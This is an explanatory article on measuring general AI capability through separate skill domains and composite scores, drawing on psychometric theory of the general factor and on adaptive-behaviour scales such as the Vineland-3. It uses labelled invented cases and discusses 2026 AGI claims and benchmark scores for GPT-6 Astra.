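# Measuring general AI capability by combining scores from separate skill domains

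## What it means to measure general capability by separate domains

One way to measure an AI system's general capability is to test several kinds of skill separately and then bring the results together. Each broad kind of skill, such as reasoning, memory or perception, is called a skill domain, and a set of tests covering several domains is called a battery. An evaluator can report the domain scores side by side as a profile or combine them into a single composite score. Psychologists have measured people this way for over a century. An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a composite score, and so is the overall score on scales of adaptive behaviour, which measure the conceptual, social and practical skills people use in everyday life. AI researchers have adopted this method, and the long-running argument about what a composite score represents now extends to AI.

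### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, The Next Web (2026) also quoted him as leaving readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post, printed in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, was mostly about the Nvidia processors behind the model. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

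There is no agreed rule for what counts as AGI, so neither man broke one. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built one, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

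The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), observed that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. The society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had not been directly evaluated on several of the proposed dimensions, and the society holds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

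Astra's available scores varied widely across benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, with tools) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (business workflows). On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. A plain average of all seven scores is therefore either 64.1 or 69.4, so the choice of software for one test changes the average by about five points. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on a composite that the firm Artificial Analysis computes from its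 own selection of tests, the same score as OpenAI's previous model.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Definition of AGI* that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far present systems are from human-level cognition, and proposed ten domains taken from a theory of human abilities. Defining AGI by measured domains is appealing whether or not these ten are the right ones, because critics can object to a particular domain, its test, or its pass mark, all of which are fixed before the next model comes out.

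A profile also separates generality from level of intelligence, which the word AGI tends to conflate. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, in Scientific American, describes the two as independent dimensions, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. In a profile, generality is the number of domains with a respectable score, and level is how high the scores go.

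All the scores in a profile must come from the same system. Within days of the AGI declarations, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Adding the proof to Astra's profile would therefore combine the abilities of two systems.

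### Turning answers into scores

A raw percentage means little until one knows how hard the test was. Psychologists therefore usually restate a result relative to a reference population. If $x$ is the raw score, $m$ the population's mean and $s$ its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean), then

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad \text{standard score} = 100 + 15z.$$

A standard score of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, 115 is higher than about 84% of the population's scores (the 84th percentile), and 130 is at about the 98th percentile. The same answers earn a different score when the reference population is different.

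Item response theory takes another route and models each question separately. In a common version, the chance that a test taker with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly is

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess, and $a$, the discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. With no guessing, a taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a taker one unit more able succeeds 73% of the time if $a = 1$ and 88% if $a = 2$. On a multiple-choice item with four options, where $c = 0.25$, a taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

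The same idea works with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, uses this kind of statistical model because benchmarks become less informative over time and none covers every system on the market. It drops benchmarks on which recent AI models all score about the same. The resulting capability scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, which is harmless for a price index but means that nobody can use the scale to conclude that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

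The worth of a score also depends on its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how closely the score would repeat if the taker sat the same test again or an equivalent one. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be very reliable and still invalid. For example, a model that saw the questions in training may get the same excellent result every time from memory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics much more than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

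Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores raise a problem of validity more than of reliability. According to Business Standard, the standard set-up deletes the model's internal reasoning after every move so that systems from different companies are tested under equal conditions, while the set-up that produced the 99.9% score lets the model keep it. Both scores might be perfectly repeatable, but they measure different things. Which one belongs in a "reasoning" or "learning" domain depends on whether the ability being measured is supposed to include remembering what one has just tried. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, declined to treat even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

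### An index or an estimate

Once the domain scores exist, someone adds them up, and the total can mean two quite different things.

On one reading, a general capability score is an index, like a consumer price index. A consumer price index combines rent, bread and bus fares, and is defined by the items included and their weights. It is not a hidden quantity that pushes up each price. Statisticians call such a composite formative, because its parts make it up. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which is partly a result of a person's income rather than the cause of it.

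On the other reading, the composite estimates a quantity that existed before anyone tested for it. Three thermometers in the same room agree because the room's temperature affects all their readings, and averaging those readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. This kind of model is called reflective, and the underlying quantity is called a latent variable, which researchers infer from scores and never observe directly. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) presents both kinds of model as options for AI evaluation.

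The readings call for different evidence. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom describe the difference in terms of exchangeability. If a composite is reflective, its tests are interchangeable samples of one ability, so swapping one memory test for another may change how precise the estimate is but not what it estimates. This claim has testable consequences, and ideally researchers could also identify the ability by other means, such as finding a mechanism. If the composite is formative, its tests need not correlate, and a different choice of tests gives a different index. No set is uniquely correct, so the makers have to justify their choice on practical grounds, above all by showing that the index predicts something people want to know, such as success in education or at work.

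If a developer trains a system hard on one test in the battery and only that score goes up, the composite score rises too. This is correct if the composite is meant as an index, since one of its component scores has risen, but it makes the composite a less accurate estimate of a general ability.

The choice of statistical method does not settle which reading is right. For example, *The Price of Intelligence* uses a latent-variable model that is reflective in form, but explicitly uses it to aggregate benchmarks.

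### Correlations, factors and components

The usual argument for the reflective reading starts with correlations. The correlation $r$ between two tests is the average product of the takers' $z$-scores on them. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests all correlate positively. This pattern, called the positive manifold, is among the best-replicated findings in psychology. Spearman explained it with a single general factor, $g$, which every test measures to some extent, plus a factor specific to each test. Later researchers found that some tests form clusters. Vocabulary and reading comprehension scores, for example, correlate more strongly with each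 other than either does with scores on mentally rotating shapes. Most modern models therefore put group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, underneath $g$.

Two techniques for summarising correlations look alike and rest on opposite assumptions. Factor analysis, in its simplest form, models the score on test $i$ as

$$z_i = \lambda_i F + e_i,$$

where $F$ is the latent factor, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its influence on the test, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test. The factor comes first and the scores follow from it. Principal component analysis runs the other way. It computes a weighted sum of the scores,

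$$C = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k,$$

and picks the weights (with their squares summing to 1) that give $C$ the largest possible variance, that is, the widest spread among the takers. Van der Maas and colleagues class factor analysis as reflective and component analysis as formative, a way of condensing data that makes no claim about why the scores correlate. Users often forget this. Borsboom (2006) gives the example of personality research, where component analyses of questionnaires often return five components and some psychologists have gone on to describe them as biologically based tendencies with causal force. A component analysis alone cannot support that.

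A small invented example shows how much a first component leaves open. Four tests correlate as follows.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Mental rotation | Figure assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mental rotation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Figure assembly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

By symmetry, the first component weights all four tests equally, at 0.5 each, so it ranks people as their average does. Its variance is the sum of the correlation matrix's sixteen entries divided by four, or 10/4 = 2.5. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the first component captures 2.5 of a total of 4, or 62.5%. That sounds like a strong general factor, since *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for human test batteries as 40 to 60%.

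If every correlation in the table were 0.5, the entries would still add up to 10. The first component would have the same equal weights and capture the same 62.5% of the variance, although this uniform battery has no clusters and the original has two. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, is 0.80 for both. The second component contrasts verbal with spatial tests in the clustered battery and captures 22.5% of the variance, compared with 12.5% in the uniform one. But a popular rule of thumb keeps only components with a variance above 1, and the second component's variance is 0.9 in the clustered battery and 0.5 in the uniform one, so an analyst who follows the rule would report a single component for both.

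The first component's share of the variance mostly restates the average correlation. When all the correlations among four tests equal $r$, the share is $(1 + 3r)/4$, so it is 25% even when the tests are uncorrelated. In Krakauer's analysis of language models on four benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 in one period and 0.73 in the next. The first component's shares were 92% and 80%, close to the 92.5% and 79.8% that the formula gives.

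Factor analysis is stricter, because a single factor restricts what the correlations can be. If only $F$ connects the tests, then $r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$, so $r_{12} r_{34} = r_{13} r_{24}$. The clustered battery violates this equation, with 0.49 on one side and 0.16 on the other. The uniform battery satisfies it, and a single factor with loadings of about 0.71 reproduces its correlations exactly.

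Even a perfect fit to a single general factor doesn't show that a general ability caused the correlations. Four tests could draw on four independent mental processes, A, B, C and D, with each test drawing equally on a different three of them and on one further process of its own. Any two tests would then share two of their four processes and correlate at exactly 0.5, as in the uniform battery, so a general factor would fit perfectly even though no process contributed to all four tests. The correlation matrix would be the same under Spearman's explanation, but an experiment could distinguish the two. Training that improved process A would raise three scores and leave the fourth unchanged, whereas an increase in a real general ability would raise all four.

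### Rival explanations of the general factor

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric $g$, the statistical regularity that test scores correlate positively, from psychological $g$, a single capacity that causes them to correlate. Almost nobody disputes the regularity, but researchers disagree about its cause. Kovacs and Conway add that a general factor follows mathematically from all-positive correlations, so reporting one is mainly a more sophisticated way of reporting those correlations, known as the positive manifold.

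Defenders of psychological $g$ have proposed several candidates for what it is, including Spearman's "mental energy", processing speed, and a particular brain network. Kovacs and Conway think there is still no adequate account. At least three other explanations account for the same correlations without assuming a general ability.

The example of processes A to D is based on Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, which holds that tests draw on many elementary processes and that two tests correlate to the extent that they draw on the same ones.

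Van der Maas and colleagues favour mutualism, a theory of development in which abilities begin separately and help one another grow. For example, a good memory makes it easier to learn words, and a larger vocabulary makes new material easier to remember. By adulthood all the abilities correlate, even though they never had a common source. If this is right, there is no gene or brain area "for $g$" to find.

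Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory refines Thomson's. It holds that tests of every sort draw most often on executive processes, the ones that keep attention on a goal, and that these processes act as a bottleneck. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* states that strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same specific domain, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process. The bottleneck accounts for the weaker correlations between tests among people of high ability, which are hard to explain with a uniform general ability. If those people have got past the bottleneck, they would differ mostly in their specific skills. For the same reason, Kovacs and Conway think a profile is more informative than an overall IQ when a person's scores diverge widely, which they expect most often near the top of the range.

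The best evidence that IQ tests measure a single general ability is that independently assembled batteries yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, as exchangeable measures of one ability should. Kovacs and Conway accept this finding, but they conclude from it that IQ tests are far from arbitrary and that a good measure of IQ is a battery large enough to cover many broad abilities. They also cite a simulation in which data generated by process overlap, with no general ability, fitted a standard model with a strong general factor. The agreement between batteries is therefore much stronger evidence that IQ is a sound index than that it measures a cause.

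Factor analysis is also limited in what it can establish about an individual, because it works on differences among test takers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable in such a model may be a real cause of differences between people without causing anything inside one person, and that conclusions about an individual need a model of that individual's own processes. The same holds for AI models. A general factor across forty of them describes how the forty differ, but finding out whether any one of them has a general ability that it uses in every task would take a different kind of study.

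## How adaptive behaviour is measured in people

A low IQ score alone does not show that someone has an intellectual disability. Clinicians also need a low score on a scale of adaptive behaviour, which is a second battery with its own domains and its own composite. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) publishes a manual that defines the condition. In AAIDD's *Adaptive Behavior*, the term covers the skills that people learn so that they can function from day to day, sorted into three kinds:

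- Conceptual skills include literacy, self-direction, and a grasp of number, money and time.
- Social skills include getting on with others, following rules, solving social problems, and being wary enough not to become a victim.
- Practical skills include personal care, work, travel, safety, health care, and using money and the telephone.

Money appears twice because knowing what a banknote is worth is a conceptual skill and paying with it is a practical one. The skills people need also change with their surroundings. The AAIDD gives the example of making a phone call, which takes very different skills now than it did twenty years ago.

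### Usual performance and best performance

Most adaptive behaviour scales measure what a person usually does, whereas an IQ test measures the best they can do, so its examiner gives standard instructions and encourages them to try hard. The National Research Council's *The Role of Adaptive Behavior Assessment* (2002), part of a report on eligibility for US disability benefits, illustrates the difference with the example of looking up a phone number. An examiner could test whether someone has the skill by handing them a directory and watching, or could ask a parent or teacher whether the person actually looks numbers up.

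The most common scales of adaptive behaviour rely on a third party who knows the person well. Direct observation is generally more accurate, as the National Research Council acknowledges, but an examiner would have to follow the person through home, school, shops and work to see what they usually do.

Clinicians accept this loss of accuracy because what a person can do may differ from what they usually do. The council describes a man with a mild intellectual disability who lives in a supervised apartment, where he knows the routines and the staff support him. He may struggle to keep a job, because the coworkers and customers keep changing and do not know his social style. For people with mild intellectual disability, such social difficulties are often a bigger obstacle to keeping a job than the tasks themselves, and an IQ test is unlikely to reveal them.

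### From an interview to a composite

The psychologist Edgar Doll published the first Vineland scale in the mid-1930s, with 117 items on everyday activities. Its descendant, the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, third edition (Vineland-3), came out in 2016 and covers people from birth to over 90. A clinician can interview a parent or carer or give them a questionnaire, and teachers have a separate form. *Reliability, Validity and Acceptability of the PEDI-CAT with ASD Scales*, an Australian study that also used the Vineland-3, reports that the full version has 381 core items. Respondents answer only those near the person's level. The interviewer starts at a suitable point, works back if the first items are too hard, and stops once the items are clearly out of reach. Even so, the interviews in that study took 89 minutes on average.

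Each item describes one behaviour. According to Pearson's *Publication Summary Form*, the publisher's technical summary, most items are rated 2 if the person usually shows the behaviour, 1 if they sometimes do and 0 if they never do. The ratings add up to a raw score for each of nine core subdomains, three in each of the domains Communication, Daily Living Skills and Socialization. Motor skills and maladaptive behaviour are optional.

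Take an invented case, Ana, who is 19. The interviewer asks her mother about friendships and conversation, and many of the answers are "sometimes". Ana's raw score for Interpersonal Relationships comes to 70. Suppose that people of her age average 82 with a standard deviation of 6. Ana is then two standard deviations below the mean. Subdomain scores, called v-scale scores, have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, so hers is 15 − 2 × 3 = 9. (The real norms also allow for skewed raw scores, but the principle is the same.)

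The next two steps each add up scores and compare the sum with the sums of other people of the same age. Three scores with standard deviation $s$ that all correlate at $r$ have a sum with standard deviation $s\sqrt{3 + 6r}$. If $r$ is 0.6, a sum of three v-scale scores has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 7.7, and a domain's standard score (mean 100, standard deviation 15) is

$$100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{sum} - 45}{7.7}.$$

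Ana's results are as follows.

| Domain | v-scale scores | Sum | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Receptive 14, Expressive 14, Written 13 | 41 | 92 |
| Daily Living Skills | Personal 14, Domestic 13, Community 13 | 40 | 90 |
| Socialization | Interpersonal 9, Play and Leisure 10, Coping 8 | 27 | 65 |

Ana's three domain scores add up to 247, which is 53 below the population mean of 300. If the domains also correlate at 0.6, the standard deviation of that sum is 38.5. Her overall score, the Adaptive Behavior Composite, is then 100 − 15 × 53/38.5, or 79. That puts her at about the 8th percentile overall, compared with about the 1st in Socialization.

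The composite is lower than the plain average of her domain scores, which is 82. A standard score reflects how rare a result is, and a low average across domains is rarer than an equally low score in a single domain, because people who do very badly in one domain usually do less badly in the others. The same pattern appears in real data from Tassé and Kim's *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* (2023), where participants' mean scores were 72.4, 75.9 and 74.8 in the three domains, but their mean total score was 70.6.

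The margin of error around Ana's score of 65 depends on which kind of reliability is used. Pearson reports an internal consistency (agreement among items) of 0.96 for Socialization. The usual formula for the typical error, $15\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$, gives 3 points, and a 95% range of about 59 to 71. But when two different interviewers assessed the same people, their domain scores correlated at only 0.70 to 0.81. With a reliability of 0.75, the typical error is 7.5 points and the range is about 50 to 80. The wider range seems the better guide when a decision about someone's benefits depends on a single interview.

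### Two other ways to rate and combine

Another widely used scale is the Adaptive Behavior Assessment System, third edition (ABAS-3), a questionnaire. In *Improving real-world skills in people with intellectual disabilities*, a study of virtual-reality training, staff used the adult form to rate 239 behaviours from 0 to 3. A 0 means the person is unable to do the behaviour, a 1 that they never or almost never do it, a 2 that they sometimes do, and a 3 that they always or almost always do. The ABAS-3 therefore distinguishes people who are unable to do something from people who are able but don't do it, whereas both get a 0 on the Vineland-3.

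The ABAS-3 groups its items into ten skill areas. *Adaptive Functioning Across Contexts* lists three as conceptual, two as social and five as practical. The overall score, the General Adaptive Composite, uses all ten. If each area counts equally, practical skills make up half of the composite and social skills a fifth, compared with a third for Socialization on the Vineland-3. Ana's weakness would therefore matter less on the ABAS-3. Weighting her three domain scores by the number of ABAS-3 areas in each domain gives an average of 86 instead of 82.

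The AAIDD's Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale (DABS), for ages 4 to 21, is designed to be most precise near the score that separates people with a significant limitation from people without one. *How Item Response Theory Contributed to the Development of the DABS* (Tassé, Thissen and colleagues, 2013) describes how the developers used data on 1,058 children and young people to cut a larger pool of items to 75 for each age group, 25 per domain.

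The developers used item response theory, which models each item separately, to decide which items to keep. Each item has a separate difficulty for each step up the rating scale. The published figures imply that a young person one standard deviation below the mean has a 61% chance of the top rating for telling the value of banknotes, while one two standard deviations below has a 5% chance. For completing job applications, the chances are 7% and 1%. The banknote item is therefore much better at distinguishing between people clinicians are unsure about, even though most young people would find it trivially easy.

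Ratings on this scale record how much help a person needs as well as how often they do something. A 3 means that they do it independently, always or nearly always. A 2 means that they sometimes do it independently but sometimes need reminders or assistance. A 1 means that they rarely or never do it without reminders or assistance, and a 0 means that they rarely or never do it at all. Frazier, Youngstrom and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Measurement of Adaptive Social Communication Behaviors*, criticise both the Vineland-3 and the ABAS-3 for lacking this feature. A therapist can't tell from a rating of "sometimes" how much prompting the person needed, and so what to work on next.

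The AAIDD's scale also covers gullibility, naiveté and skill with technology. When it launched the scale, the AAIDD (2018) said that other standardised instruments did not measure these.

### One low domain can be enough

AAIDD's *FAQs on Intellectual Disability* gives the current diagnostic rule, which has three parts. The person's IQ must be about two standard deviations or more below the mean, which is a score of roughly 70 or lower. Their adaptive behaviour must be that far below the mean too, in at least one of the conceptual, social and practical domains. Both limitations must have appeared before the age of 22. The AAIDD expects clinicians to weigh measurement error and other evidence rather than treat these numbers as strict cutoffs.

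The adaptive half of that rule does not use the composite. Ana can be compared with Ben, another invented case, who scores 73 in every domain.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scores | 92, 90, 65 | 73, 73, 73 |
| Plain average | 82 | 73 |
| Composite | 79 | 68 |
| Any domain at 70 or below? | Yes | No |

Ana meets the adaptive criterion and Ben does not, although Ben has a lower average and a lower composite. A clinician who applied a cutoff of 70 to the composite would find that only Ben qualified, and one who applied it to the plain average would find that neither did.

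Real criteria have differed in this way. The National Research Council's *The Relationship of Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior* (2002) quotes a 1996 definition from a division of the American Psychological Association. It required either a summary score two standard deviations below the mean or at least two part scores that low. Ben would meet those cutoffs, but Ana would not.

The argument for the single-domain rule is that strength in one skill does not make up for weakness in another. Ana's reading will not help her much when a coworker takes advantage of her, and the purpose of the diagnosis is to find out what support she needs. The rule is harder to defend for Ben, who is weak in every domain. It seems odd to turn him away over three points in each when the typical measurement error may be larger. The AAIDD allows for clinical judgement, which matters most for people like him.

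A rule of this kind also gets easier to satisfy as domains are added, so the choice of domains partly determines who qualifies. If domain scores were independent, about 7% of the population would be two standard deviations below the mean in at least one of three domains, and about 21% in at least one of ten. Real domains correlate, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. The National Research Council commissioned simulations of people with IQs from 60 to 70, using the correlations in the manuals of older scales. With four part scores, as on the original Vineland, 20 to 30% of the simulated people had at least one score of 70 or below, and 6 to 12% had at least two. With the nine or ten skill areas of the first ABAS, 34 to 40% had at least one and 21 to 23% had at least two. Part of that rise came from the ABAS's closer correlation with IQ, but the council attributes some of it to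 the longer list.

### Three domains, one factor, or both

Researchers have argued for decades over whether a single underlying ability produces the scores in every domain. If it did, clinicians could use a total score with one cutoff instead of a profile of domain scores. The National Research Council cites a 1979 review which concluded that adaptive behaviour has several dimensions and that a total score is inappropriate, and reports that both sides have had firm adherents since. Some of the disagreement comes from method, because analysts tend to find fewer factors when they start from subscale totals than when they start from individual items.

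*Is the Vineland-3 Comprehensive Interview Form a Multidimensional or Unidimensional Scale?* (Farmer, Floyd and McNicholas, 2021) found support for both structures in data on 2,560 members of the Vineland-3's norm sample, divided into four age groups and two independent samples. Exploratory factor analysis, which estimates the number of factors from the data, pointed to one factor at every age. However, several factors were favoured at every age by confirmatory factor analysis, which tests models the researcher specifies in advance. These results can be compatible because scores can share enough variance for one dimension to dominate while the remaining correlations still form clusters, as in the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests.

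Support for the Vineland's three-domain structure is weaker in autistic people, with whom researchers often use it. In *Factor structure of the VABS-3 Comprehensive Parent/Caregiver form in autistic individuals*, Wilkinson, Farmer and colleagues (2024) tried to test whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in people who speak and people who speak very little, but abandoned the comparison because the three-domain model already fitted poorly. A one-factor model also fitted poorly, and they advise caution with both the domain scores and the composite in this group. Frazier and colleagues found only a few factor analyses of the Vineland-3, all on subscale scores. These suggested one to three factors, and the models often fitted badly. For the ABAS-3, they found two studies, possibly of the same data, and both supported the three domains.

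Some fit statistics look much better. *Evidence of validity and reliability of the adaptive functioning scale* tested a model of a Brazilian scale for children and adolescents, with social, conceptual and practical domains under one general factor. The comparative fit index was 0.99 (above 0.90 is acceptable), and the root mean square error of approximation was 0.03 (below 0.08 is acceptable).

That is good evidence for the three domains, at least in a sample in which 83% of the children were developing typically. It is hardly evidence for the general factor on top. Three domains have only three correlations among them, and a general factor has three loadings with which to reproduce them. If the correlations are $r_{12}$, $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$, the first loading is

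$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}},$$

and the other two follow in the same way. Unless a loading comes out above 1, the general factor reproduces any three positive correlations exactly. A model with a general factor then fits precisely as well as one in which three separate domains merely correlate, so fit cannot decide between them. It would take a fourth domain to put the general factor at risk.

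Test makers can also create the domain structure through the items they choose. When Tassé and colleagues selected items for the Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale, one criterion was that the items in each domain share a single factor. If later data showed clearly defined domains, that would partly reflect how the items were selected.

On balance, the domains overlap enough for a composite score to be a reasonable index, though they differ enough that a profile of separate scores is also useful. The division into three domains comes more from clinical convention than from factor analysis. *The Application of Adaptive Behaviour Models*, a systematic review, found twelve tools with between two and six factors, and only a third of the tools had three. Factor analysis also cannot show that a domain is missing, a point the National Research Council takes from the psychologist Stephen Greenspan.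 For example, no gullibility factor will appear if no item asks about gullibility.

### How closely adaptive behaviour follows IQ

Alexander (2017), in *The Relation between Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior*, pooled 148 samples with 16,468 people and estimated a correlation of 0.51 between IQ and adaptive behaviour, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusual spread of scores. The two measures therefore share about a quarter of their variance.

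With a correlation of 0.51 and normally distributed scores, people with an IQ of exactly 70 would average 85 on adaptive behaviour, and only about 13% of them would score 70 or below. Measuring adaptive behaviour therefore adds a lot of information to an IQ score. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes a straight-line relation, and Alexander found that the relation tends to weaken as IQ rises. In one data set, adaptive behaviour did not increase with IQ above about 100.

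The correlation with IQ also varies by domain. Tassé and Kim found correlations of 0.64 for conceptual skills, 0.39 for social skills and 0.28 for practical skills, so a scale with more conceptual items will agree better with IQ. The National Research Council describes a children's scale that left out everyday cognitive skills and had almost no correlation with IQ. It also reports that at very low levels of functioning, intelligence tests and adaptive scales use nearly the same items and give almost identical results. The figure of 0.51 therefore reflects both how these abilities are related in people and which items test makers chose to include.

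### Who answers, and which edition

A score also depends on the respondent. *Parent-Education Professional Concordance of Adaptive Functioning and Autism* compared parents' and education professionals' ratings of 233 autistic children of lower ability on the Vineland's second edition. Agreement was low for both whole domains and single items. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since a child may dress without help at school but not at home. But respondents also have biases, which the National Research Council says include a tendency to give the socially desirable answer, a tendency to say yes, and a halo effect, in which people rate those they like as more capable.

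The format affects scores even when a parent answers both times. In Autism CRC's *Reliability and acceptability of the Vineland 3 for Australian children and youth*, the interview form indicated greater impairment than the questionnaire, probably because an interviewer can ask open questions and follow up on the answers.

A new edition of a test can also change scores. Farmer, Adedipe and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, second and third editions*, found that people with intellectual and developmental disabilities score lower on the Vineland-3 than on the Vineland-II, and that the gap tends to be larger for people with lower ability. The two editions agreed least in Communication. Someone who scored 85 on the old edition would score about 71 on the new one, a drop of 14 points that puts them almost at the diagnostic cutoff. For someone with an old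 score of 40, the drop was about 19 points. A clinician who switched editions between assessments could easily mistake the effect of the new test for a loss of skills.

### What could carry over to AI systems

Most AI benchmarks, like IQ tests, measure best performance. The developer picks the software around the model, the instructions are clear, and the task has a definite end. A test modelled on adaptive behaviour scales would instead record how often a system finishes a random sample of the jobs people actually give it. Two systems with the same benchmark score could differ a good deal on this measure.

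The ratings from the Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale would transfer almost unchanged to AI systems. A system that files an expense claim correctly on its own nearly every time would get a 3, and one that succeeds only when a person steps in with reminders would get a 1. A profile that records support in this way could also include results like GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, each labelled with the support the system had.

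A single-domain rule suits decisions about whether to let a system work unsupervised. An agent that reasons very well but treats whatever it reads on a web page as true is somewhat like Ana, and a high average would hide the problem. Evaluators who adopt such a rule would need to settle the list of domains first, since every extra domain is another chance to fail.

Ana's score of 65 is based on age norms, which compare her with other 19-year-olds. A language model has no comparable group. If it were compared with other models, its score would fall whenever a better one came out, even if the model stayed the same. Measures that place a system on a scale of item difficulty avoid this problem because they don't need a peer group.

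Informants are also a poor fit for AI systems. A parent has watched a child for years and in many settings, while a typical user sees only a small part of what a system does and may rate it generously because it is pleasant to talk to. Clinicians use informants only because they cannot follow a person around all day, but a company that keeps records of its system's work can sample those records, subject to its users' privacy, and count what the system did.

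## How the list of domains is chosen

A profile can only reveal weaknesses in the domains it includes. Researchers have drawn up lists of domains from correlations among people's test scores, the wider findings of cognitive science, and experts' descriptions of what people can do. The lists have a lot in common, but they differ in how they treat movement, social skill, speed, creativity and metacognition, which is the ability to know and manage one's own thinking.

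### Human test scores and CHC theory

The ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy and rests mainly on factor analysis. The theory began in the early 1940s, when the psychologist Raymond Cattell split Spearman's general factor in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Crystallised intelligence is the use of what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary. Part of the evidence for the split was that fluid ability declines earlier in adult life, while vocabulary holds up well.

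From the 1960s, Cattell's student John Horn added abilities including visual and auditory processing, short-term memory, retrieval from long-term memory, and speed. Horn did not believe in a general factor and left it out.

John Carroll worked on a much larger scale, re-analysing more than 460 data sets for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) that other researchers had collected over most of the twentieth century. He factor-analysed the tests in each data set, then the correlations among the resulting factors. Because the studies had used different tests and names, he also had to judge which factors were the same ability. He ended up with three levels: about 70 narrow abilities, eight broad ones and a single general one. For example, memory span (how many digits someone can repeat back) is a narrow ability that belongs to a broad memory ability.

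In the late 1990s Kevin McGrew, who later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, merged Horn's list with Carroll's hierarchy. The main broad abilities in recent versions are fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, learning efficiency, fluency of retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, reaction speed, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Longer versions add touch, smell and movement, which IQ tests rarely cover.

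The merger did not resolve whether there is a general factor, which Carroll's theory includes and Horn's does not. The four tests in the earlier example show why the data may not settle this. Tests of the same kind (two verbal, two spatial) correlated at 0.7, and tests of different kinds at 0.4. A model in Horn's style has a verbal and a spatial factor that correlate at 0.57, with each test loading 0.84 on its own factor. A model in Carroll's style has each test loading 0.63 on a general factor and 0.55 on a separate verbal or spatial one. Both models reproduce every correlation exactly, apart from rounding. Even with enough broad abilities to test a general factor, a model that lets those abilities correlate freely always fits at least as well as one with a general factor, so the choice depends partly on how much an analyst values simplicity.

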